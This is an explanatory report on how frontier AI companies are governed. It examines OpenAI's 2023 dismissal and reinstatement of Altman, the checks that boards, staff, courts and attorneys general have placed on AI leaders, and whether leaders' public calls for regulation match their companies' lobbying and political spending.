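Some decisions that look like sacrifices may have had other causes. In an exchange described in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei answered a critic by listing things Anthropic had done at a cost to its business, including applying strict biology filters, refusing to sell to companies based in China and delaying the model Mythos. Mowshowitz agrees that these were expensive, but thinks that in several cases Anthropic had to act as it did for other legitimate reasons that the public couldn't see.

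Every AI company also has reasons to spend too little on safety, whoever runs it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) lists several. Safety research is expensive at the start, and competitors get much of the benefit. One company's disaster would damage the whole industry's reputation. A company also can't pay out more than it owns, so it would bear only part of the cost of the worst catastrophes. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, and he argues for compulsory insurance, so he has an interest in finding such problems, but economists have long known of them in other industries.

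One of Trout's explanations concerns leaders. Young industries attract overconfident founders, and he thinks these founders are prone to the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. Something similar could happen with a dangerous technology, because the people who most underestimate the danger are the most likely to build it. The industry would then be less careful than the average expert would like, even if every chief executive sincerely followed their own judgment.

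Meta and xAI had the lowest grades in both years. They are also the two companies where shareholders have no practical way to remove the chief executive. That may not be why their grades were low, because both companies were also trying to catch up with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in those years. A company that is behind has a reason to skip tests even if shareholders can remove its chief executive.

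## Can boards and employees overrule a leader?

Shareholders have no practical way to remove Musk or Zuckerberg, but OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023. He returned in less than five days. His removal is the only publicly known attempt by a board to dismiss the head of a frontier AI company, so much of what people believe about such boards is based on that one case.

### The dismissal and return of Altman

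OpenAI was controlled by a nonprofit whose board had six members: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three outsiders who held no shares in OpenAI. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University. Their duty was to OpenAI's mission of making sure AGI benefits humanity.

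Sutskever sided with the outsiders, which gave them four votes out of six. On Thursday 16 November they told Murati, then the technology chief, that she would become interim chief executive, and at noon on Friday they told Altman that he was fired. OpenAI (2023) said in its announcement that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company that night.

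Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor but had no seat on the board. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 court documents and found that Microsoft's leaders learned of Altman's firing 10 to 15 minutes before he did. By Saturday evening, their lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary to support him and had the papers ready to file on Monday morning. Nadella later confirmed Microsoft's estimate that hiring OpenAI's staff would cost roughly $25 billion, including the value of shares they had been promised. That averages about $32 million for each of some 770 employees, though senior people would have received far more.

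Sutskever testified that the directors met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). On Sunday the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Nadella then announced that Microsoft would hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to come.

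On Monday the staff published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reported around 500 signatures at first. By the end of the day, 747 of the 770 staff had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever was among those who signed.

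The staff also had a large payment at stake, because they were weeks away from being able to sell shares to a group led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the dismissal had put the sale in doubt. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the sale was back on track after Altman's return, with buyers ready to take at least $1 billion of stock. According to Farrow and Marantz's April 2026 New Yorker profile of Altman, Thrive had suggested it would complete the deal only if he came back.

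For an employee, signing was the safer choice whatever the board did. If the directors gave way, employees' shares would keep their value, and if they didn't, Microsoft had promised jobs. Someone who stayed while everyone else left might have held shares in a company with almost no staff. But money may not have been the deciding factor. Many employees admired Altman, nobody had told them what he had done wrong, and Farrow and Marantz report that colleagues pleaded with people who hesitated.

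On Tuesday the two sides settled. Altman texted Microsoft's executives to ask which new directors they could accept. According to GeekWire's *Strong, strong no*, Nadella admitted in court that he had objected to two candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, but said the board could have ignored him. Altman proposed D'Angelo, the software executive Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, and they became the new board. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats. Altman returned as chief executive without a board seat and agreed to an outside review.

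The law firm WilmerHale carried out the review. OpenAI announced in March 2024 that the firm had interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. The firm concluded that the old board had acted in good faith after losing trust in Altman, but that his conduct did not require his removal. Gerut (2024) reported in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* that the firm also criticized the directors for not foreseeing the upheaval and not letting Altman answer their concerns. The new board declared its full confidence in Altman and gave him back his board seat.

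OpenAI published only a summary of the inquiry's findings. Farrow and Marantz report that WilmerHale never wrote a full report and instead briefed Taylor and Summers orally. Several people close to the inquiry told the reporters it seemed designed to limit what came out. Taylor called it "thorough and independent". But he and Summers oversaw an inquiry into Altman, who had proposed them for the board. Without a written report, nobody else can check their conclusion.

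### What the directors had against him

Musk's lawsuit put most of the people involved under oath. Toner testified that the board acted on a pattern of behavior, not a single cause, and cited Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", according to Fortune (2026). McCauley described "repeated crisis events" that she traced to Altman's behavior, and said the directors had real doubts about trusting what he told them, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports. Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and at the board's request he wrote a 52-page document alleging a "consistent pattern of lying". Murati, whom Altman had promoted, complained that he told one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

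Toner and McCauley also learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released. Altman said it was a "research preview" of existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that he testified he had not been trying to deceive the directors.

Farrow and Marantz read Sutskever's memos, along with notes that Amodei had kept about Altman while he worked at OpenAI. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of the papers as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". They found no single damning document, but some of the examples in the profile concern safety:

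- In December 2022 Altman assured the board that a safety panel had approved several features of GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial ones.
- Microsoft released an early version of ChatGPT in India before completing a required safety review. Altman did not mention this to the directors in many hours of briefings.
- In 2023 Altman apparently told Murati that, according to OpenAI's chief lawyer, a model called GPT-4 Turbo needed no safety approval. When she checked, the lawyer wrote that he was "confused where sam got that impression". OpenAI has called the matter "not a big deal".

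Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) reports that WilmerHale found the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The examples above are compatible with that finding because the directors weren't claiming that a particular model was dangerous. They thought they couldn't rely on what Altman told them about safety or anything else. Part-time directors have few other ways to learn what a company is doing, so they can hardly supervise a chief executive they don't believe.

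### Why the dismissal failed

OpenAI's rules did not require the directors to give in. In their letter, the staff alleged that the board had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". A board whose duty is to humanity could reasonably think so if closing the company would stop dangerous work or hand it to more careful people. But closing OpenAI would have done neither, because Altman and most of the researchers would have continued the same work at Microsoft, with no nonprofit above them.

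The merger with Anthropic might have avoided that, but Microsoft could probably have blocked it. According to GeekWire, Microsoft's first investment, in 2019, gave it approval rights over any merger. Farrow and Marantz report that Amodei, who then led OpenAI's safety team, had been furious to discover this provision because it undercut a promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with, and start helping, a safer project that came close to AGI first.

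The board could take away Altman's title, but the staff, money and computers would have followed him. Investors can force out a founder, as Uber's did when they pressed Travis Kalanick to resign as its head in 2017, but OpenAI's investors pressed for Altman's return. An article in Lawfare concluded soon afterwards that meaningful self-regulation through "clever corporate forms" is an illusion. Toner and McCauley similarly argued in the Economist that without outside oversight "this kind of self-regulation will end up unenforceable" (quoted in TIME, 2024). They had just lost their board seats, so they aren't neutral, but they had seen the problem firsthand.

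Another explanation is that the directors did the job badly. Nadella called it "amateur city" in court and said he couldn't get clear answers about their reasons, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Even Shear, whom they had just appointed, threatened to resign unless they produced evidence of wrongdoing, as *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* reports. Sutskever said in a deposition that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. IAI's *We need to democratize AI* objects that the directors were themselves unaccountable, since four people made a decision of great public importance and explained it only in the vaguest terms.

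The directors had some reasons for saying so little. Their lawyers had advised them on the wording, and their evidence came from executives who still worked under Altman. Farrow and Marantz write that Sutskever sent his memos as disappearing messages because he was terrified of being found out. But the directors were asking 770 people to accept a decision that might cost them a lot of money, and couldn't show those people the reasons for it. They also failed to keep Murati and Sutskever, their two best witnesses, on their side.

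Most of the evidence has since come out, and Altman is still chief executive. That suggests a fuller explanation would not have been enough, although staff who heard it that weekend, before anyone organized a letter, might have been more receptive than people reading about it years later. Better preparation could have reduced the number of signatures, but it would not have removed Microsoft's offer, which made signing less risky, or the doubt over the share sale, which gave employees a financial reason to sign.

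### Have the new checks been used?

The settlement replaced two directors who worried about AI risk with men better known in business and government. Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he suggested had a background in safety. Nadella answered that he didn't think safety was the problem, and that the board needed "the right sort of maturity" to keep OpenAI from collapsing. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she had worried about the new board's lack of safety experience.

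OpenAI has since added Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, who chairs its safety and security committee. When OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024, Altman was a member, but he left that September. It gained a firmer legal basis in October 2025, when the attorneys general of Delaware and California set conditions for accepting OpenAI's restructuring. The main ones are:

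- On safety and security, the directors of the business may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.
- The committee belongs to the nonprofit and can order extra safeguards or stop a release.
- Its chair does not sit on the board of the business, but can attend that board's meetings and see its papers.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.
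- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors must be people who do not also sit on the board of the business.

The last condition matters because the nonprofit is supposed to supervise the business. In May 2026 the nonprofit had eight directors, including Altman. According to Courthouse News, all except Kolter also sat on the business's board, so they were supervising themselves.

Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether his committee had ever stopped or changed a release, saying its proceedings were confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the committee is working well. If a committee never blocks anything, that could mean staff prepare carefully because they expect its questions, or that it approves whatever it is shown.

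The attorneys general have a clearer record. In May 2025, after talks with them, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business. OpenAI's staff pressed the 2023 board to resign by threatening to join Microsoft, but they couldn't force out a state official that way. However, the attorneys general act to protect a charity's purpose, and they lack the staff to judge whether a new model is ready for release.

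Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has never publicly overruled Amodei. Its known decisions are mostly appointments, such as those of software entrepreneur Jay Kreps in 2024 and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025. In February 2026, the board, including directors chosen by the trustees, unanimously approved dropping the promise to pause. The company's reasons may have persuaded those directors, but the trust did not prevent the largest known retreat from Anthropic's safety commitments.

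If the trust tried to remove Amodei, it would face some of the same forces that defeated OpenAI's board. OpenAI's founders and staff had to threaten to leave, but Anthropic's could win by a vote if Mowshowitz is right that together they can overrule the trust.

Since Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, its staff can sell shares on the open market once any restrictions on sales expire, so no single investor can hold up their payout as Thrive reportedly did. But they would see the share price fall within minutes of a leader's dismissal. The listing also made it easier for shareholders to sue. Under Delaware law, they must normally hold 2 percent of a public benefit corporation's shares to sue to enforce its duty to balance its purpose against profit. At Anthropic, that would be about $33 billion of shares. For a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. Such a lawsuit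 would still be hard to win, because the law protects directors who made an informed decision and had no personal interest in it.

Courts are also the main check on Zuckerberg and Musk. Zuckerberg planned to issue nonvoting shares, which would have let him sell stock and keep control, but he abandoned the plan in 2017, days before he was due to testify in a shareholders' lawsuit. In January 2024 a Delaware judge canceled Musk's 2018 pay award from Tesla, finding that directors too close to him had approved it. Tesla then moved its legal home to Texas, and Delaware's supreme court restored the award in December 2025. Both cases were about how a leader treated other shareholders, and someone who thought Grok or a Meta model was unsafe would have had no comparable claim.

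### What employees have been able to change

AI researchers are few and hard to replace, so in theory they have more power over their company's leaders than most employees do. OpenAI's researchers used this power in November 2023 to support Sam Altman after the board fired him. Researchers who have opposed a leader have had mixed results.

Resignations by individuals have changed little. Leike's resignation in May 2024 did not save the Superalignment team. Later that year, OpenAI also dissolved Campbell's team, which prepared for the effects of AGI. The company offered the team's members other jobs, but Campbell left because she saw none that would let her do the work she cared about. Each such departure also removes someone who might have objected next time, so a company can become less cautious without anyone there changing their mind.

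Employees have had more success when many of them threatened to leave together. In 2018 about 4,000 people at Google signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyze drone footage, and around a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it removed that promise from its principles in February 2025.

Farrow and Marantz describe a similar episode at OpenAI around the same time. Under what staff called the "countries plan", the company would get rich by playing governments against one another for access to its technology. Executives dropped the plan after several employees talked about quitting. Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, told the New Yorker that Altman always seemed to give more weight to the risk of losing staff than to the risk of a war between great powers. OpenAI says it discussed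 only ways to encourage countries to cooperate, and Brockman denies that he seriously considered auctioning AI to governments.

Leaders with firm control have found it easier to ignore their staff. Hundreds of Facebook employees stopped work for a day in June 2020 over Zuckerberg's decision to leave up posts by President Trump, and he did not reverse it. In 2022 SpaceX fired employees who had helped write an open letter calling Musk's public behavior a distraction and an embarrassment. Zuckerberg and Musk now run the AI work at Meta and xAI, though neither dispute was about AI safety.

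Documents have sometimes been more effective than protests. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, promising never to criticize the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, and those who signed could not reveal that the agreement existed. Kokotajlo had left that spring because he no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly. He had refused to sign, although he believed this would cost him most of his family's wealth.

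Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the clause. Vox then published company documents, with his signature, that gave OpenAI the power to take back the shares. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees it would not enforce the agreements and released most of them from their promise. That July, Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements had contained similar terms and said it would not enforce them.

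This is probably the clearest case of staff forcing a leader to reverse himself on a matter related to safety, but it was an unusually easy one. The rule was hard to defend in public and threatened the savings of everyone who still worked there. OpenAI gave up almost nothing by dropping it and did not have to delay any product. A demand for three more months of testing would have none of those advantages.

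The release allowed more people to speak. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six signed anonymously. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked companies to avoid agreements that forbid criticism over risks, provide an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and independent experts, support a culture that tolerates open criticism, and not retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline.

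Reporting a concern inside the company can be risky too. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on OpenAI's Superalignment team, sent some of the company's directors a memo about what he considered weak protection against foreign spies. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He says the company told him the memo was a major reason, but OpenAI says the concerns he raised did not lead to his dismissal.

Lawmakers later adopted part of what the letter had asked for. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids the largest AI developers to punish certain employees for warning the authorities about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if the company has broken no law. It defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Companies must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for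 reporting such dangers and tell their directors how it is used. But the law covers only people whose job is to assess or manage these dangers, so it might not protect an engineer who came across one by chance. In November 2025, the European Commission opened a confidential channel for reports about AI companies.

An outside authority can also give weight to former employees, who can no longer threaten to quit. In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees asked the court hearing Musk's lawsuit to consider their evidence that the nonprofit's control had been central to how OpenAI recruited them. Several also signed an open letter urging the attorneys general, who could block OpenAI's plan to end that control, to protect it. OpenAI dropped the plan a few weeks later. It was also under pressure from Musk's lawsuit, other charities and the attorneys general, so nobody can say how much the former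 employees contributed.

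## Do leaders' warnings and calls for regulation match what their companies do?

Two state attorneys general obtained more from OpenAI than its own board had. In the summer of 2026, several company leaders said they wanted governments to have more power over the most capable models. Their companies' requests to lawmakers and the recipients of the political donations are a better guide than these statements to how much regulation they would accept.

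### What the leaders asked for

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed regulating the most capable models the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates planes. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would undergo outside tests in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a release. Anthropic had previously asked mainly for transparency laws, which make companies publish their safety procedures and test results. Amodei's explanation is that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so stricter rules might have missed them.

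Hassabis followed on 14 July with a proposal for a "Frontier AI Standards Body". He based it on FINRA, which is funded by US stockbrokers and polices them under federal supervision. Companies would at first submit their models for review voluntarily, but review could later become a condition of selling them. Altman based his proposal on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Countries and companies that met the standards of a US-led forum would get access to the best models and to each other's markets.

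Two other leaders argued for spreading AI widely. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on 24 July in defense of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Four days later Zuckerberg argued that giving everyone a "personal superintelligence" would prevent a handful of companies and governments from controlling the future. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* contrasts Huang and Zuckerberg's fear of a few gatekeepers with Amodei's fear that dangerous abilities will spread faster than anyone can contain them.

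Each proposal suits its author's company:

| Leader | Proposal | How it suits his company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei | Federal agency that can block releases | Anthropic already runs such tests, and its business customers would value official approval |
| Hassabis | Industry-funded standards body | Google can easily pay its share and would have a say in the standards |
| Altman | International forum that certifies countries and companies | Countries would join partly to get products like OpenAI's |
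| Zuckerberg | Powerful AI for everyone | Meta earns its money by advertising to billions of people |
| Huang | Open-weight models | People who download a model need chips to run it |

Amodei also called in late July for tighter controls on chips and on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Chips and distillation have both helped Chinese developers build open-weight models that compete with Anthropic's. One of these models, Kimi K3, had just reached the level of the best American models. Altman's company, OpenAI, sells closed models but signed a letter that Huang organized in support of open ones.

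A leader whose public positions suit their business may still be sincere, because people also choose businesses that match their beliefs. Someone who thinks powerful models are too dangerous to give away will naturally start a company that keeps them closed. A government with the power to block releases could also easily have used it on Anthropic first.

The government had already intervened without any such law. Officials who feared cyberattacks restricted or delayed access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and then to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The Trump administration still publicly opposed anything like a drug regulator for AI, although Axios reports that officials privately admitted a hands-off approach was untenable. Because companies could no longer expect to be left alone in the absence of a law, they gave up less by asking for regulation in 2026 than they had in 2023. A law that named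 the risks and required evidence might be easier for them to live with than unexpected government intervention, and Amodei's plan includes protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, still attacked the plan as a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licenses. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, answers that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

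### What their companies asked lawmakers for

OpenAI has the longest record of calling for regulation while resisting specific rules. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models and revoke the licenses of companies that broke the rules. A month later TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied to soften the EU's AI Act. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied to soften it. In a 2022 paper for European officials, OpenAI had argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Altman could fairly say that he wanted licenses only for models much more capable than GPT-3, but that doesn't explain why he told senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous".

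SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, divided the companies more clearly:

- OpenAI opposed it, arguing that such rules were a matter for the federal government.
- Google and Meta opposed it too.
- Anthropic asked for amendments, including the removal of penalties for poor safety practices that had not yet caused harm. After legislators made many of the changes, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, but he did not formally endorse it.
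- Musk said that California should probably pass it.

Musk supported the bill, but his company xAI released Grok 4 the next year without a safety report, so a leader's position on a bill may reveal little about his own company. Similarly, in March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, having incorporated xAI earlier that month.

California's next attempt was SB 53, a narrower transparency law that also makes large developers report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed in 2025. OpenAI asked the governor to let companies comply by following federal or European arrangements. According to WIRED, much of Silicon Valley fought the new transparency requirements in California and New York, and Anthropic now considers self-reporting insufficient and is urging states to require more.

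Anthropic's support for New York's RAISE Act came later and was less consistent than Amodei suggests in his essay, which lists the act among the laws that Anthropic helped to pass. The original bill would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm. In June 2025 Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, complained that it was too broad and could hurt smaller companies. In December the governor signed a milder version that was close to California's law and that both Anthropic and OpenAI supported.

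Lawmakers in Massachusetts and other states have proposed making outside audits compulsory. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored RAISE, criticized OpenAI for trying to weaken or defeat these proposals. Bores wrote that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists "to do the very opposite". The criticism is awkward for Altman, whose own plan calls for outside testing. He would probably reply that he wants one national system instead of fifty state systems, as Hassabis and Amodei also say they do. But a national system may never be created, so defeating the state proposals could leave outside audits voluntary.

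Meta's actions have matched its leader's statements most closely, though such consistency doesn't necessarily make a company safer. Zuckerberg plays down the risks of AI, and Meta opposed SB 1047 and refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code, and xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security.

### Anthropic's draft law

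Under federal preemption, Congress can pass a law that overrides state laws on the same subject. AI companies generally want this because it would save them from following different rules in each state. In 2025 Amodei publicly opposed a ten-year federal ban on state AI laws, calling it too blunt. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The bill would have overridden the laws in California, New York and Illinois that Anthropic says it supported.

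The draft was also much weaker than what Amodei had proposed four months earlier. The table draws on his essay, Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026).

| | Amodei's essay | Anthropic's draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who tests the models | A government agency, or private evaluators that the government authorizes and inspects | Private evaluators that certify themselves |
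| Who can stop a release | The government | A federal court, at the request of the Commerce Department |
| How great the danger must be | "Unacceptable risks" in four areas | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured |

Evaluators have a reason to be lenient if they can certify themselves and the companies choose among them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected evaluators to compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. The court would have to consider how blocking a model might harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, pointed out that the draft didn't require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model on the market. The word "imminent" could also matter, because a model that might help someone build a weapon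 in a year may not pose an imminent risk today.

Hashim compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. That bill also overrides state laws on frontier AI, but it sets standards for evaluators. Anthropic's draft would go further in stopping state courts and legislatures from suspending a dangerous model, and it would never let the Commerce Department write its own safety standards. Hashim grants that Anthropic's draft is better than the FRONTIER Act on security, models that escape containment, and the risks of automated AI research.

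Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said that the draft left out some things the company wants in law and that its wording on preemption was "not precise enough". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepts that nobody opens a negotiation with an ideal law. But he argues that lawmakers would take a draft from Anthropic as a starting point, and says he would have found this one unacceptable even as a compromise.

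On 7 December, Amodei said he had not read the text. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that, by his account, some congressional offices had asked for legislative language, and his team went beyond its task by producing what looked like a complete bill. He also called the preemption language too broad.

If that account is right, Anthropic's lobbying departed from Amodei's views on the policy he had written about at greatest length, and his essays are a poor guide to what the company's staff tell Congress, at least when he isn't overseeing them. The account is embarrassing enough that it seems unlikely to have been invented.

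Amodei has defended Anthropic's past lobbying as pragmatic, saying that the company sought the strictest rules that could realistically pass. This is plausible for 2024, when the governor vetoed SB 1047 even after the amendments. It is less plausible for October 2026, because the FRONTIER Act was already before Congress and a pragmatist had no obvious reason to ask for less. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic feared officials using new powers against it more than it feared them lacking power over the whole industry. That fear is understandable after the Pentagon's blacklisting and the restrictions on Fable and Mythos, and it would explain the court order but not the self-certified evaluators.

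### Money for elections

Federal lobbying reports for 2024 show $24.4 million from Meta, $1.76 million from OpenAI and $720,000 from Anthropic. Meta's total covers everything it lobbies on, including privacy and child safety. The sums for the 2026 elections were larger and more directly about AI. These were the main commitments known in February 2026:

| Source of the money | Amount | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
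| Leading the Future, whose donors include Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | $125 million planned | Elect candidates who favor light regulation |
| Meta | $65 million | Support candidates friendly to the AI industry, mostly in state elections |
| Anthropic | $20 million | Support candidates who favor safety rules, through the group Public First |

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Brockman and his wife gave it $25 million in 2025. It made Bores its first target when he ran for Congress after sponsoring the RAISE Act. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) describes the super PAC's plans and Anthropic's pledge.

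Brockman donated his own money, and OpenAI can say that the donations don't represent the company. But he is its president, and he was paying to defeat a supporter of safety rules while Altman was preparing to call for international certification. Anthropic's spending was consistent with its leader's speeches, but it was only a little over a tenth of what the other two planned to spend.

Anthropic's donation shows that AI companies don't all privately want the same thing from government. Whether its motives are good is still unclear, since a company could also pay for rules that handicap its competitors.

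### Do they mean it?

Leaders who warn about AI may believe what they say. They may also be advertising, since saying a technology is powerful enough to end the world can make it attractive to investors. Or they may hope for regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the companies they were meant to restrain. One person can have all three motives, but each would lead us to expect warnings from different people at different times.

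Several leaders warned about AI before they had an AI company to promote, as we would expect if their warnings were sincere. In February 2015, three months before he proposed OpenAI to Musk, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Musk compared AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014. Amodei co-wrote a well-known paper on AI accidents in 2016, five years before he founded Anthropic. The founders also expressed fears about AI in emails that they had no reason to expect the public to read.

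That is good evidence of what they believed then, but weaker evidence of what they believe in 2026, after a decade in which their fortunes and reputations have come to depend on building AI. Altman's tone changed as OpenAI grew. In November 2023 he said he didn't think everyone was going to go extinct, and his 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* doesn't mention extinction. The models' good behavior may have reassured him, but by then he was also selling them to the public and had a commercial reason not to frighten customers.

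Most heads of the larger technology companies have played down the dangers of AI, which suggests that warnings of catastrophe are not mainly a way to sell it. Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fears of an AI takeover were "more hysterical" than valid. Nadella told WIRED in 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI, and the same year Huang told the New Yorker that AI was "no different than how microwaves work". Zuckerberg evidently thought the warnings would hurt the industry. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he invited Musk to dinner in 2014 to persuade him to stop raising the alarm, partly because it might give lawmakers the wrong impression of companies like Facebook.

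The marketing explanation could still apply to young companies, which needed to convince investors that their products would change everything. Microsoft and Meta already had customers and money. Merchant (2026), in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out*, argues that talk of extinction leaves Anthropic and OpenAI "poised for maximal profit". He recalls that the computer scientist John McCarthy later admitted coining the term "artificial intelligence" while trying to get money for a summer study in 1956. Fudan University researchers similarly read Amodei's June essay as partly a message to investors about Anthropic's head start in complying with new laws.

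Anthropic's share sale gave critics more evidence to cite. Its prospectus has 335 pages, about 100 of them on risks, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026). The same month, Clark told an International Monetary Fund meeting in Bangkok that the singularity, the point at which technology outstrips its makers, had already begun. The speech may have been good publicity. The risk pages are weaker evidence for the critics, because US companies have to warn investors of serious risks and can face lawsuits if they don't.

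Some warnings carry risks for the companies that make them. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Employees have also issued warnings that reflect badly on their companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with much of this and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Hubinger's fear is hard to explain as advertising. It doesn't prove that Amodei shares it, but he has spent years recruiting people who think this way.

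Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering", and the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece, makes much the same case against Amodei. Regulation can favor large companies because they can more easily absorb the cost of complying. If a compulsory audit cost $10 million (an invented figure), that would be 1% of what a company spends on a $1 billion training run, but a third of the money of a startup with $30 million. Axios notes that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while startups and open-source developers would struggle.

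However, most proposals exempt small companies. SB 53 puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Amodei's plan would apply only above a threshold of computing power. The companies that would have to comply are mostly the ones asking for the rules. A threshold could still hurt a developer that trains a very large model and gives it away, because it would pay for the tests without earning anything from the model.

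The companies' lobbying is the larger problem for this explanation. If strict rules would protect the leading companies from competition, OpenAI, Google and Meta should have welcomed SB 1047, but they opposed it. Their lobbying fits a milder kind of self-interest, in which companies want rules they can easily follow, preferably national ones that replace anything tougher. OpenAI's efforts against state audits and Anthropic's leaked draft both look like examples of this.

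De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, examined 75 safety documents from three AI companies and found that the companies were similarly selective in calling for regulation, and otherwise presented their internal committees as the answer. They also concluded that the documents spread responsibility among companies, users and governments without making clear who is accountable. Their analysis was interpretive, not quantitative, and they didn't compare the documents with lobbying.

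One argument that the leaders are insincere is that they ask for too little. In *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, Hashim asks why someone who expects extreme danger would make such timid proposals. Hashim wrote this when Amodei still favored starting with transparency, and the June essay went much further. His question applies more strongly to the October draft. A sincere person might ask for little because he thinks nothing more can pass, but that would give him no reason to undercut a stronger bill that others had already introduced.

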